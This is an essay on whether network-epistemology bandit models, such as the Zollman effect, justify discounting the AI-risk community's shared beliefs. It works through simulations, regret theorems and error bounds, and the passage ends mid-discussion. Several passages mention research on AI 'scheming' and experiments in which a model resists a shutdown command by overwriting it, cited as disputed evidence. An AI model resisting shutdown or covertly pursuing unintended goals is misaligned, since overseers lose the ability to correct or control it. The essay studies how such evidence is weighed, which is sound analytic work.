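# Whether bandit-style network models apply to beliefs about risks that cannot be tested

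## What the model assumes and why it is applied to AI risk

Network epistemology is the study of how the pattern of contacts within a group affects what its members come to believe. Economists and philosophers of science mostly study this using small mathematical models in which simulated researchers gather evidence, share it with their contacts and revise their beliefs. In some of these models, researchers in sparser networks reach the truth more often than those in denser ones. Philosophers call this the Zollman effect, after Kevin Zollman.

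Some people believe that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They form a close community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same handful of buildings, and *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) treats them as a single "AI safety epistemic community". The argument from the models is that close communities can converge on error, so these people's agreement should count for little.

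If this conclusion is right, a hundred concordant opinions from this community are only weak evidence that AI is dangerous, but an outsider still learns nothing about whether it is. Showing that close communities can go wrong also does not show that this one has. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) describe network models of this kind as "how-potentially" stories, which direct attention to something that might happen in a real community. They think such a story most deserves following up when the effect survives changes to the model, or when there is reason to think that the model's conditions hold in the real case. Those conditions therefore matter a good deal when the model is applied to AI risk.

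### A doctor with two drugs

Rosenstock and colleagues introduce the model with a group of clinicians who all treat a disease with drug X, whose success rate they know. A company then releases a new drug, Y, with an unknown success rate. Each clinician prescribes the drug she thinks is better, observes her patients' results and hears about her colleagues' results. She switches if these results convince her that the other drug is better.

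Economists call this a two-armed bandit problem. "Bandit" is slang for a slot machine, and a gambler at a two-armed machine can find out which arm pays more often only by pulling them. Suppose that X cures half of all patients and that Y cures either 60% or 40%. The doctor's credence is how strongly she believes that Y is the better drug, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. She prescribes Y if her credence is above 0.5 and X if it is below.

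Say she starts at 0.6, or odds of 3 to 2 in favour of Y. She gives Y to ten patients and four recover. How far should that move her? She compares how probable the result would be if Y were the better drug with how probable it would be if Y were the worse one. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, she multiplies her odds by it:

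odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Each recovery is 0.6/0.4 times as probable if Y is better as if it is worse, and each failure is 0.4/0.6 times as probable. Four recoveries and six failures give a likelihood ratio of (0.4/0.6)², or 4/9. Her odds fall from 3:2 to 2:3, her credence drops from 0.6 to 0.4, and she goes back to prescribing X. She may well be making a mistake, because a drug that cures 60% of patients will cure four or fewer out of ten about one time in six.

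She will never discover the mistake on her own, because prescribing X gives her no evidence about Y. Only colleagues who still prescribe Y can correct her belief, and whether their results reach her depends on the network, which is the set of links along which agents share what they find. In a complete network every agent hears from all the others, while in a ring each hears from only two neighbours.

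More communication links between researchers can hurt a group as well as help it. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, imagines four medical researchers whose credences that a new treatment is better than the old one are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two above 0.5 try it. The new treatment is better, but both trials come out slightly against it, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.6. After all four hear both results, their credences fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and the group never tries the treatment again. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her credence would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have run a second trial. With these numbers, the probability that both trials come out against the treatment is 0.16.

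The group is now in lock-in, meaning that it holds a false belief and no longer produces the evidence that would correct it. Zollman uses the example as an illustration and draws no general lesson from it.

### What the argument takes from the model

Anyone who carries this story over to AI risk takes five assumptions along with it.

1. Agents face the same choice again and again.
2. Each choice has a payoff that the agent can see, and agents agree on how to read it.
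3. An agent's credence decides what she tries, and so decides which data the community collects.
4. Agents share their results honestly, and what they share is the results themselves, not their opinions.
5. There are enough rounds of learning before anything final must be decided. Zollman's simulated communities stop only when everyone has given up the new option or everyone holds a credence above 0.9999 that it is better.

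Zollman uses payoffs to represent experimental outcomes, so an agent who picks the option with the best expected payoff is also pursuing the theory she thinks most likely to be true. The lack of literal payoffs from theories about AI therefore doesn't rule out applying the model to them. The model does require an experiment whose result is more probable under one theory than under the other, and some agreement about how much more probable. In a later version, which Rosenstock and colleagues also describe, agents begin with beliefs spread over every possible success rate, but each can still recognize a success.

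The assumption that evidence is belief-dependent matters more. Evidence about an option arrives only if someone believes in the option enough to try it. Zollman notes in a footnote that if the researchers were passive observers, news about the abandoned treatment might still reach them. And if work on the old treatment also taught them something about the new one, they could keep learning about the new one after everybody had dropped it. In either case, the group could recover from wrongly abandoning the new treatment.

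Drug Y has no obvious counterpart in the case of AI. If the counterpart is building powerful AI systems, the false belief that could lock in is that such systems are too dangerous to build, because people who believed this would not build them and would never find out they were wrong. But companies that are less worried, or that are worried and build anyway, produce new systems all the time, and anyone can watch what happens. If the counterpart is instead research into whether AI systems might turn against people, the belief that could lock in is that there is nothing to find, because people who believed this would not look. The model's warning would then apply to the sceptics. In the model, an agent who keeps trying an option keeps getting data about it, so an agent can be permanently wrong only by neglecting an option worth trying. A critic of people who believe in AI risk therefore has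 to say what they are neglecting.

A related complaint fits the believers better. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examine experiments on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that an AI system's makers did not intend. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they observe that a small set of overlapping authors from a "tight-knit community" wrote most of the papers reporting such behaviour, and that worried researchers may be prone to over-interpret what they see. So belief does seem to affect who runs the experiments. But Summerfield and colleagues fear a biased reading of plentiful data, and the doctors in the simple model cannot make that error because they all read four recoveries in ten in the same way. The doctors go wrong through bad luck followed by a lack of data.

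### What AI-risk believers believe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out Joe Carlsmith's leading version of the belief as a chain of claims about the period up to 2070: it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; there will be strong incentives to do so; agents with the right goals will be much harder to make than agents that merely look attractive to deploy; some agents with the wrong goals will seek power over people; this will escalate until humanity is fully disempowered; and that will be an existential catastrophe. The support is mainly general arguments, above all that power is useful for almost any goal (the "instrumental convergence" thesis), along with analogies and small examples of AI systems that learned something other than what their makers wanted.

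Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fall short. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not necessarily rob a bank to get it, because other things matter too. Similarly, showing that power is useful to AI agents does not show that they would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and, as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none.

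This dispute is about whether conclusions follow from premises, and it has no close counterpart among the doctors. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) grants that the evidence a bandit provides amounts to "at least a very limited notion of 'argument'", but a tally of recoveries is very different from an objection such as Thorstad's.

### Three meanings of "cannot be tested"

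People often call beliefs about existential risk untestable, and they can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that no observation bears on the claim. Every possible result would then be equally probable whether the claim was true or false, so the likelihood ratio would always be 1 and no evidence should change anyone's credence. Observations do bear on Carlsmith's chain as a whole, since people will be able to see, for instance, whether powerful AI agents become affordable. The last link comes closest to being untestable in this sense, because no experiment will settle whether a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, which some philosophers deny.

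Or they may mean that the claim can be tested only by proxy, through observations indirectly connected with the risk. Summerfield and colleagues describe one such test, in which researchers give an AI model a series of maths problems, tell it partway through to shut down, and see whether it overwrites the command. But the likelihood ratio is itself in dispute. Suppose two honest people both start with a credence of 0.1 in the risk, and both learn that a model resisted shutdown. One thinks this result is three times as probable if the risk is real as if it is not, and moves to 0.25. The other thinks the set-up of the experiment would have produced the behaviour in any case, and stays at 0.1. Adding or removing links between them and other people will not by itself show which ratio is right.

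The third possibility is that the outcome would settle the matter but comes too late, or leaves no one to learn from it. The nearest medical equivalent would be a drug that doctors must give to everyone at once, including themselves, and whose effects appear only years later. If the belief is false, evidence against it may slowly accumulate in the years up to 2070 and beyond, but if it is true, no community will be around, or free, to act on the decisive observation.

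Each of these meanings conflicts with a different assumption of the model. If nothing bears on the claim, agents have no informative results to share, only opinions. If the claim can be tested only by proxy, agents have results to share, but the model wrongly assumes that they agree on how to read them. If the outcome is late or final, agents cannot choose repeatedly over many rounds, though they may still have proxy tests in the meantime. Much of the disagreement about AI risk seems to involve the last two cases together. People cannot observe the decisive outcome, and they disagree about how much the available proxies are worth.

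### Where the evidence comes from

A bandit is only one way to model a community. Zollman's survey chapter *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) groups the field's models by the kind of learning problem people face. For AI risk, the most important difference between these problems is where the evidence comes from.

In search models, people have to seek out information. These models include bandit models and "landscape" models, in which agents explore hundreds or thousands of options to find the best. Agents' beliefs affect what they do, which affects what they learn next, and lock-in through neglect requires this feedback loop.

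In a second family of models, people receive evidence regardless of what they believe. In the Laputa framework, for example, simulated people receive information from the world and from one another while they work out whom to trust. Much of what people learn about AI reaches them this way. When a company releases a new system or a laboratory publishes a test, the news reaches people whether or not they are worried about AI.

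Other models pool opinions without adding new evidence. Each person starts with an opinion, hears the opinions of others and adjusts, perhaps by averaging or by siding with the majority, and the process repeats until opinions settle. Zollman says that information "merely arrives" in these models too, but all of it arrives at the start. Pooling can lead to double counting, in which people treat opinions that share a source as separate evidence. If ten people read the same essay and each reports a 30% chance of catastrophe, an outsider who treats their reports as ten independent judgements counts the essay ten times.

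Zollman puts models in which people exchange reasons for and against a claim in a separate category, and these look closer to how people dispute Carlsmith's premises.

The classification matters for the argument against AI-risk believers because the argument's conclusion could be right even if the bandit model is the wrong way to support it. If a community mostly pools opinions, its shared belief might deserve a heavy discount because the same opinions are counted more than once, even if nothing in the community corresponds to doctors abandoning a drug. To argue this, the critic would need results about opinion pooling rather than the bandit model's results about doctors.

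As of early December 2026, no published work appears to apply a bandit network model to belief in AI risk, though there are recent models of related problems. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulate communities that weigh two eighteenth-century theories of combustion, one based on oxygen and the other on phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly release. Their agents receive new measurements in every round whichever theory they favour, so they do not have to search for evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) contains a formal model of how people and language models that learn from each other could become stuck in a false belief, but that belief is not about the dangers of AI.

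## Simulations in which communities learn from trials

Zollman took the model for the doctors' problem from *Learning from Neighbors*, by the economists Bala and Goyal (1996; journal version 1998). They studied how a new crop or technology spreads when people such as farmers judge it partly by their own results and partly by their neighbours'. In the model's simplest form, people face the same choice as the doctors, between one action with a known success rate and one with an unknown rate.

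Like the doctors, Bala and Goyal's agents always take whichever action currently looks better, even when trying the other would teach them something useful for later. They also draw no conclusions from their neighbours' choices. If a neighbour keeps planting the new crop after a bad harvest, for example, an agent doesn't infer that the neighbour may have heard good news from somebody else. Bala and Goyal made these simplifications to keep the mathematics manageable.

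One of their examples has infinitely many agents in a line. Each agent sees the results of the agents on either side of her, and all of them also see the results of the same five agents, whom Bala and Goyal call the Royal Family. Suppose that the new action is better and pays off 60% of the time, and that every agent starts with a credence between 0.5 and 0.69 that it is better. They all try it. About 1% of the time, all five members of the Royal Family fail on this first try. Every agent then sees at least two more failures than successes, because she and her two neighbours can have at most three successes to set against the family's five failures. Two surplus failures multiply her odds by 4/9, which lowers even the most optimistic agent's credence below 0.5. All the agents then give up the better action permanently, although most of them succeeded with it.

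Bala and Goyal prove that without the Royal Family, the same society settles on the better action with probability 1. The proof relies on agents whose neighbourhoods do not overlap, so that their luck is independent. If each has at least some fixed probability λ of never seeing enough bad results to make her give up the better action, the probability that all k such agents give it up is at most (1 − λ)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. One agent who persists is enough, because her neighbours learn from her results that the action is better, and their neighbours learn it from theirs. A Royal Family undermines this argument because everybody's neighbourhood then contains the same five people.

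### Zollman's version

No real community is infinite, so Zollman simulated small ones. The 2007 model runs as follows.

1. Action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.501. Agents know the first figure, and they know that the second is either 0.501 or 0.499.
2. Each agent receives a random starting credence that B is better, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
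3. In each round, an agent whose credence is above 0.5 tries B 1,000 times, and an agent whose credence is below 0.5 tries A 1,000 times.
4. Each agent updates by Bayes' rule on her own results and on those of everyone linked to her. Results from A teach her nothing about B.
5. The run ends when every agent chooses A or when every agent's credence in B is above 0.9999.

In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), a later paper that starts from the same model, the group's learning can also end in only these two ways.

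Zollman ran 10,000 simulations for each group size and compared a ring, a complete network and a "wheel", which is a ring with one member linked to everybody. The ring was the most reliable, followed by the wheel and then the complete network, and the order for speed was the reverse. Zollman then tried every possible network of three to six agents. Six-agent networks found the better action in roughly 80% to 90% of runs, depending on their shape. The best single predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist. Inequality in the number of links did not predict success. In small groups, a Royal Family therefore seems to do harm because it adds links, not because its members are central.

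Some failures do not depend on the links between agents. If every agent happens to start below 0.5, nobody ever tries B, and the group is locked in before it has seen any data. This happens to one group in 8 with three agents, one in 64 with six and one in 1,024 with ten.

In 2010 Zollman published the version in which agents' beliefs are spread over every possible success rate, using research on stomach ulcers as the illustration. Two random numbers between 0 and 4 set the shape of each agent's starting belief and work much like a handful of remembered successes and failures. Rosenstock and colleagues report that the runs last 10,000 rounds and that sparse networks again do better. In this version, extreme starting beliefs can also keep a group from giving up on B too soon. These beliefs take more evidence to shift, so some agents keep trying B through a run of bad results even in a dense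 network. But Wu and O'Connor (2021) recount in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that when the agents are stubborn and the network is also sparse, learning becomes so slow that the group looks like one that never agrees.

### One bad round

The effect of the links is easiest to calculate in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio then means adding the ratio's logarithm to the log-odds. A credence of 0.5 is a log-odds of 0, and a credence of 0.55 is a log-odds of about 0.2.

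With success rates of 0.501 and 0.499, each success with B adds 0.004 to an agent's log-odds and each failure subtracts 0.004. If B is the better action, a batch of 1,000 trials contains on average 501 successes and 499 failures, which adds 0.008. The standard deviation, or the typical variation due to chance, is about 0.126 per batch. This is about sixteen times the average gain, so almost half of all batches lower the agent's log-odds even though B is better.

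If ten agents all start at 0.55, they all try B. In a complete network, each agent adds up the same ten batches. The total has a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If it falls below −0.2, which happens about 24% of the time, all ten agents abandon B and no more data on it arrives. This requires 4,974 or fewer successes in 10,000 trials, where the expected number is 5,010.

In a ring, an agent sees three batches, her own and two others. Their total has an average of 0.024 and a standard deviation of about 0.22, so she abandons B about 15% of the time. The group locks in only if all ten agents abandon B together. Since each batch reaches only three people, the ten batches would have to contain a total of about 0.67 of log-odds against B, spread evenly enough to put off everybody. They contain that much evidence against B less than 3% of the time, whether or not it is evenly spread.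 In nearly every case somebody is still trying B in the next round, and the new results may lead neighbours who gave up on B to try it again.

A group that survives the first round can still give up later. If B is better, an agent who starts with credence c (above 0.5) has a probability of at most (1 − c)/c of falling to 0.5, the point at which she gives up. Her odds against B start at (1 − c)/c and reach 1 when she gives up. They rise and fall with the results, but their average over all the results she might get stays the same. An agent at 0.9, for example, starts with odds of about 0.11. Because the odds can never be negative, their average would exceed 0.11 if they reached 1 more than 11% of the time, so her chance of giving up is at most 11%. For an agent at 0.55, the limit is 82%.

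In a complete network everyone sees the same results, so everyone's log-odds shift by the same amount and the most optimistic agent is always the last to give up. Whether the group locks in therefore depends only on her. When N agents start with random credences, averaging the ceiling over her possible starting credences shows that the probability of lock-in is at most 1/(N − 1), which is 11% for ten agents and about 1% for a hundred. A larger group is safer mainly because it is more likely to include someone who is almost certain of B from the start.

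### How large the effect is

Zollman thought the ring would be more reliable than the complete network at any setting of the model. Rosenstock and colleagues checked this by varying B's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the number of trials in a round from 1 to 6,000 and the size of the group from 4 to 100, with at least 10,000 runs for each combination. For most combinations they found no difference in reliability.

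With ten agents and 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage drops to less than 2 percentage points once B succeeds 51% of the time, and disappears from 52.5% upwards. This is because misleading batches become rarer as B's success rate rises. A batch contains more failures than successes nearly half the time when B's true rate is 50.1%, about a quarter of the time at 51%, and about one time in twenty at 52.5%. At 52.5%, ten batches taken together almost never mislead anyone, so pooling them does no harm in a complete network. Smaller batches increase the ring's advantage, because agents then reconsider more often and after shorter runs of luck.

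The ring's advantage in accuracy is smaller in larger groups. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the truth in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. The complete network's failure rate of 0.88% is close to the ceiling of 1/99, or about 1.01%. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average, while the ring took 1,977. With each agent running 1,000 trials per round, the complete network used about 2 million trials and the ring nearly 200 million. The ring therefore needed about a hundred times as many trials to lower the failure rate by less than one percentage point.

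The effect therefore occurs only when B is barely better than A, the group is small and each round produces little data. Rosenstock and colleagues call such problems difficult. They do not deny that real communities may face them, but they object that nobody knows which real communities correspond to which settings of the model, or even to which model. They conclude that people should worry somewhat less about the effect than the early papers suggested.

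### Cheaper ways to avoid giving up too soon

Even where the problem is difficult, cutting links is a strange remedy, because it withholds good data from people exactly when good data are hard to get. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compares it with the alternatives by varying the density of the network, the size of the community, the strength of its members' starting beliefs, the way members learn and the presence of "weak ties" (occasional links between otherwise separate groups). Reducing connections is only one of several ways to improve a community's accuracy. The gains often require a great deal of extra resources, and Jonard and colleagues want anyone who applies these models to real institutions to take those resources into account.

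Wu and O'Connor reach a similar view by asking what a real scientific community could do. A single gambler facing two slot machines can do well by playing the better-looking machine most of the time and the other one occasionally, a well-studied strategy. A community could do the same by keeping a few laboratories at work on unpopular ideas and letting everyone read the results, which would require money from a funding body but no secrecy. Left to themselves, scientists will probably do too little of this, because whoever explores an unpopular idea will likely fail, while everybody shares the benefit if it succeeds. Wu and O'Connor suspect that limiting communication usually does more harm than good, but they allow exceptions. For example, four teams produced images of a black hole for the Event Horizon Telescope by working in isolation on the same data and comparing their images only at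 the end. Their isolation checked whether independent methods would agree, which is a different benefit from the one in the bandit model.

A critic of a close community can infer little from its density alone about how well it guards against lock-in. A tightly linked group that funds its own dissenters may be less prone to lock-in than a loose one in which everybody pursues the most promising idea.

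### Changing where the evidence comes from

In every simulation so far, evidence has been belief-dependent, because only agents who favour B produce results on it. Here, each of the ten agents instead receives a fresh batch of 1,000 trials of B every round, whatever she believes, and shares it with her neighbours as before. Everything else stays the same, including the starting credence of 0.55. The table gives the probability that an agent wrongly favours A after a given number of rounds.

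| Rounds | Agent with no links | Agent in a ring | Agent in a complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 24% |
| 5 | 20% | 26% | 25% |
| 20 | 26% | 24% | 16% |
| 100 | 21% | 12% | 2% |
| 300 | 12% | 3% | under 0.1% |

At first the well-connected agents do worse. All agents start above 0.5, which is the correct side, and seeing more data gives them more chances to fall below it through bad luck. The first-round figures are identical to those in the ordinary model, since everyone tries B in that round anyway. But here an agent who falls below 0.5 continues to receive results, and these favour B on average. From the fifth round onwards the complete network is more accurate than the ring, and it keeps this lead until hardly anyone in either network is wrong. Nobody can lock in to the wrong belief, so even an agent with no links eventually reaches the right one, and links only bring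 her more data sooner.

A small supply of outside evidence can also lead a community back to an option it has abandoned. Suppose all ten agents have abandoned B with credences of 0.45, and one clinic outside the group publishes a batch on B every round. The average batch adds 0.008 to everyone's log-odds, so at that rate the agents gain the 0.2 they need to return to B in about 25 rounds, though individual runs would vary a lot. Work on a rival theory can also provide evidence, and Wu and O'Connor add that in the extreme case a single test can decide between the two theories. Keeping several lines of work going might then matter little.

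Simulations of agents who explore fit this account. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman devised a model, which Rosenstock and colleagues reran, in which each agent usually takes the action with the best average payoff so far but takes the other one with a fixed probability. The worse action always pays 0, and the better one pays 1 on average with a standard deviation of 9, so it often looks bad. In groups of eight over 1,000 rounds, the ring earned more when agents explored 5% of the time, and the complete network earned more when they explored 35% of the time. These payoffs are averaged over the whole run, so they reflect how long a group stays wrong as well as whether it is wrong at the end. Evidence about the better action never stops in either case, but at 5% it comes in so slowly that a group misled early on spends a long time on the worse action. Dense connections can do more harm when the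 evidence depends more on what people already believe.

If no evidence arrives, nobody's credence changes, so the ring and the complete network give the same result. Even the members of a dense group do not come to agree, because in this model they can share only data, and there are none. People who do converge without evidence must be pooling opinions.

Belief-dependent evidence does not explain all the harm that dense networks do in simulations. Angere and Olsson (2016) used the Laputa framework, in which evidence arrives whatever agents believe, and still found that groups did worse as their networks became denser, because extra links exposed agents to more low-quality information. The effect reversed when agents passed on only what they judged highly certain and did not repeat old information without new support. But Laputa's agents pass on testimony, which may be mistaken or may repeat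 what others have said, whereas Zollman's agents pass on complete and accurate results. Among people who share raw results and interpret them the same way, density causes lasting error only by cutting off the supply of new results.

### Is scarce evidence just a difficult problem?

A critic could reply that this strengthens the case against AI-risk believers. The Zollman effect is strongest in difficult problems, where good evidence is scarce. Few questions have scarcer evidence than whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, so we should expect a close community to go wrong on it.

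The reply confuses weak evidence with a lack of evidence. In a difficult bandit problem the evidence is weak, but an agent who keeps trying B can collect an unlimited amount of it. To go from even odds to a credence of 0.9999, an agent needs 9.2 of log-odds, and at 0.008 a batch this takes about 1,150 batches, or 1.15 million trials. If B's advantage were ten times smaller, it would take a hundred times as many trials, about 115 million. The ring does well in such problems because the simulation allows it all the rounds it needs. Shrinking B's advantage further only slows learning, until the advantage reaches zero. Then nobody learns anything, and the ring does no better than other networks. A question with no evidence is therefore not just an especially difficult bandit problem, because it lacks the mechanism behind the effect.

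The ring also helps little when the evidence is weak and time is short. Suppose again that ten agents start at 0.55, but now they must make a final choice after one round. Suppose also that their credence is accurate on average, so that B is better in 55% of such cases and worse in the other 45%. With no data, they would choose B and be wrong 45% of the time. An agent in a ring would be wrong about 44% of the time, and an agent in a complete network about 41%. Extra evidence that people read correctly can't raise the expected rate of error for a single decision. Sparse links help only if the group has enough later rounds to use the diversity they preserve, and people may have to act on their beliefs about a catastrophe long before then.

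Part of the reply still holds, because some research on AI risk does depend on what researchers believe. People rarely spend years on a danger they consider imaginary or a safety method they consider hopeless. If such a line of work produces weak but usable results and there is time for many rounds of it, a dense community could abandon it too early, as the doctors abandoned drug Y. But the warning would apply only to that line of work, and it would not show that the community's belief in the danger was false.

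People also often disagree about how to interpret the evidence that does exist about AI, which no setting of Zollman's model represents. More data may then move their credences further apart. Suppose the same two people, who both start with a credence of 0.1 in the risk, see five roughly independent experiments in which an AI model resists shutdown. The one who thinks each result is three times as probable if the risk is real moves to 0.96, while the one who thinks the set-up would have produced the behaviour whether or not the risk was real stays at 0.1.

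## Theorems on hidden, late and irreversible outcomes

The doctors in the simulations can see how each patient fares, find out quickly, and continue treating patients after a bad outcome. People who decide about advanced AI may have none of these advantages. Computer scientists and statisticians have proved theorems about what a learner can still achieve without them. Unlike a simulation, a theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions.

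Most of these theorems concern regret, the difference between the reward a learner gets and the reward she would have got by choosing the best action every time. If drug Y cures 60% of patients and drug X cures 50%, a doctor who gives X to 100 patients has an expected regret of ten cures. A learner is improving if her regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, because her average loss per round then shrinks towards zero. But if regret grows in proportion to T, the average loss does not shrink, and her later decisions may be no better than her first.

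### Payoffs that nobody sees

Partial-monitoring games model learners who may not see their own payoffs. In each round the learner picks an action and an outcome occurs. One table gives her loss for each combination of action and outcome, and a second gives the signal she sees. She knows both tables, but the signal is all she learns about the round. A bandit is the special case in which the signal is her loss.

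According to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012), Piccolboni and Schindelhauer introduced the finite version in 2001 and proved that some of these games are "hopeless". Bartók, Foster, Pál, Rakhlin and Szepesvári sorted the games into four classes in 2014, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for all games with finitely many actions and outcomes. The table gives the worst-case regret of the best possible strategy, leaving out constants and logarithms.

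| Class | Growth of regret | After a million rounds | A medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | One drug is never worse than the other |
| Easy | √T | 1,000 | The doctor sees whether each patient recovers |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | Only a painful biopsy, which does the patient no good, reveals which drug works |
| Hopeless | T | 1,000,000 | The doctor never learns how any patient fares |

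A hopeless game contains at least two possible worlds that produce the same signals whatever the learner does, although different actions are best in them. Suppose action Y is better than action X by Δ in one world and worse by Δ in the other. Since the signals are the same, the learner behaves the same way in both. If she picks Y in a share p of the T rounds, her regret is (1 − p)ΔT where Y is better and pΔT where X is better. These add up to ΔT, so whatever her strategy, her regret is at least ΔT/2 in at least one of the worlds. A game can avoid this only if it is "globally observable", as *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) calls it. Roughly, this means that the learner could eventually work out which action is better by combining the signals from all the actions.

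The classification assumes that the learner knows both tables and that her loss in any single round is limited. It also takes the worst case over all possible worlds, so it rules out a guarantee but not good judgement. A doctor who never sees her patients again may still have excellent chemical reasons for preferring Y, and may be right. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) mentions a less demanding definition of regret, which compares a learner in a hopeless game with a standard she could achieve. People who cannot observe a catastrophe in advance do well by that standard if they make the best use of their evidence.

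The dispute about AI models that resist shutdown fits this framework. In one possible world, models resist because the risk is real. In another, there is no risk, and models resist because of how the experiment is set up. If resistance is equally common in both worlds, repeating the experiment won't change the odds between them, however many times researchers do it. An experiment that changed the suspect part of the set-up might change the odds, if its results differed between the two worlds.

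### The best that any group could do

Balakrishnan and Tong (2020), in *Advanced Statistical Theory I*, give an exact limit on how well anyone can choose between two hypotheses that start out equally probable. Whatever rule people use to read the evidence,

chance of error ≥ (1 − TV)/2

and the best rule achieves equality. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the evidence separates the hypotheses. To calculate it, take each possible result, find the gap between its probabilities under the two hypotheses, add up the gaps and halve the sum. TV is 0 if every result is equally probable under both hypotheses and 1 if no result is possible under both.

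For the proof, any rule can be written as a list of the results after which people accept the first hypothesis. They make a mistake if a listed result occurs when the second hypothesis is true, or an unlisted one when the first is true. The chance of error is therefore ½ × (1 − D), where D is the probability of a listed result under the first hypothesis minus its probability under the second. No list can make D larger than TV.

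If a drug cures either 60% or 40% of patients, the total variation distance (TV) between the two possibilities is 0.2 after one patient, so even the best rule for deciding which cure rate is correct is wrong 40% of the time. With ten patients, the TV is about 0.47 and the error rate is about 27%.

If ten doctors each treat one patient and pool their results, they are wrong 27% of the time. If nine of them instead ignore their own patients and copy the first doctor, the group is wrong 40% of the time. No network can have an error rate below 27%, because whatever the doctors tell one another, their final verdict depends only on the ten results and perhaps on chance events unrelated to the drug. The 27% bound applies to every rule for reaching a verdict from that information.

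This is consistent with the Zollman effect, because a ring helps in the bandit model by leading people to produce new results, which raises TV. When the evidence doesn't depend on what people believe, a complete network whose members share raw results and interpret them correctly has already reached the limit.

Weak evidence adds up if the errors are independent. Suppose a proxy test comes out positive 51% of the time if a risk is real and 49% of the time if it is not. After 100 independent tests the best rule is still wrong about 42% of the time, but after 10,000 it is wrong only about 2% of the time. The rules that Balakrishnan and Tong give for combining observations require this independence. Ten thousand experiments that share one doubtful set-up may provide little more information than one.

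The bound also assumes that people know how probable each result is under each hypothesis and have already worked out everything the hypotheses imply. Real people have not worked out all these implications, so someone who notices a gap in the argument for AI risk, as Thorstad thinks he has, can bring others closer to the limit without making a new observation.

### Results that come after the deadline

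A decision can depend only on what people know when they make it. If every informative result arrives after the deadline, people decide as they would if those results never came. The evidence they have by then has the same distribution under both hypotheses (a total variation distance of 0), so with equal priors they are wrong half the time.

Delay does far less harm in a long series of decisions than in a short one. Suppose evidence arrives whatever the learner does, the success rates stay the same, and each result comes d rounds late. Each of her decisions is then as good as the one a learner without the delay would have made d rounds earlier, so the delay adds at most d rounds' worth of regret. A ten-round delay is negligible over a million rounds, but over nine rounds it leaves her with no evidence.

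For AI, much depends on which evidence comes early. People will learn whether powerful AI agents are affordable, and whether companies have strong incentives to build them, well before they learn whether such agents seek power and succeed. Learning that the first two are true should raise anyone's estimate of the risk somewhat, because Carlsmith's argument requires both. But sceptics such as Thorstad mostly dispute the argument's later steps.

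### Mistakes that end the learning

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The learner cannot tell beforehand which is which, so no learner can guarantee a good result. Most learning theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that a learner can make up for any mistake later.

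In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each action and cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. They call the agent asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it can still achieve, whichever environment it is in. This standard is lenient because an agent in an inescapable trap meets it automatically. They also assume that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal rewards forever.

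Under these assumptions the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. "Incapacitated" means that it no longer has any recognizable opportunity to destroy itself, which for an advanced agent in the real world would be a severe loss of ability. The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying everything, because experience can never exclude the possibility that one more attempt would bring maximal rewards forever. If some course of action carries a 1% chance of destruction each time, the agent has a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and that chance goes to zero as the attempts continue.

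One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

A learner who wants to survive has to leave some questions unsettled, and a good Bayesian reasoner will sometimes do so even when it risks only lost reward. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a familiar action always pays ½. Another action either pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or never pays. The agent starts out 50% confident that it never pays, and an early attempt is worth making. If an attempt at step 100 fails, this confidence rises to 102/103, and further attempts are no longer worth giving up the familiar reward. Permanently abandoning an option looks like a failure of the group in the doctors' case, but here it is the sensible policy, even though the agent may be wrong about the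 option.

A learner who cannot safely test a risk can instead learn from someone who already knows what is safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models such a learner. Her payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and she tries to maximize the product of these probabilities. She never sees them and can only ask a mentor, who shows her what he would do in the present situation. The model also assumes "local generalization", which means that the mentor's choice in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

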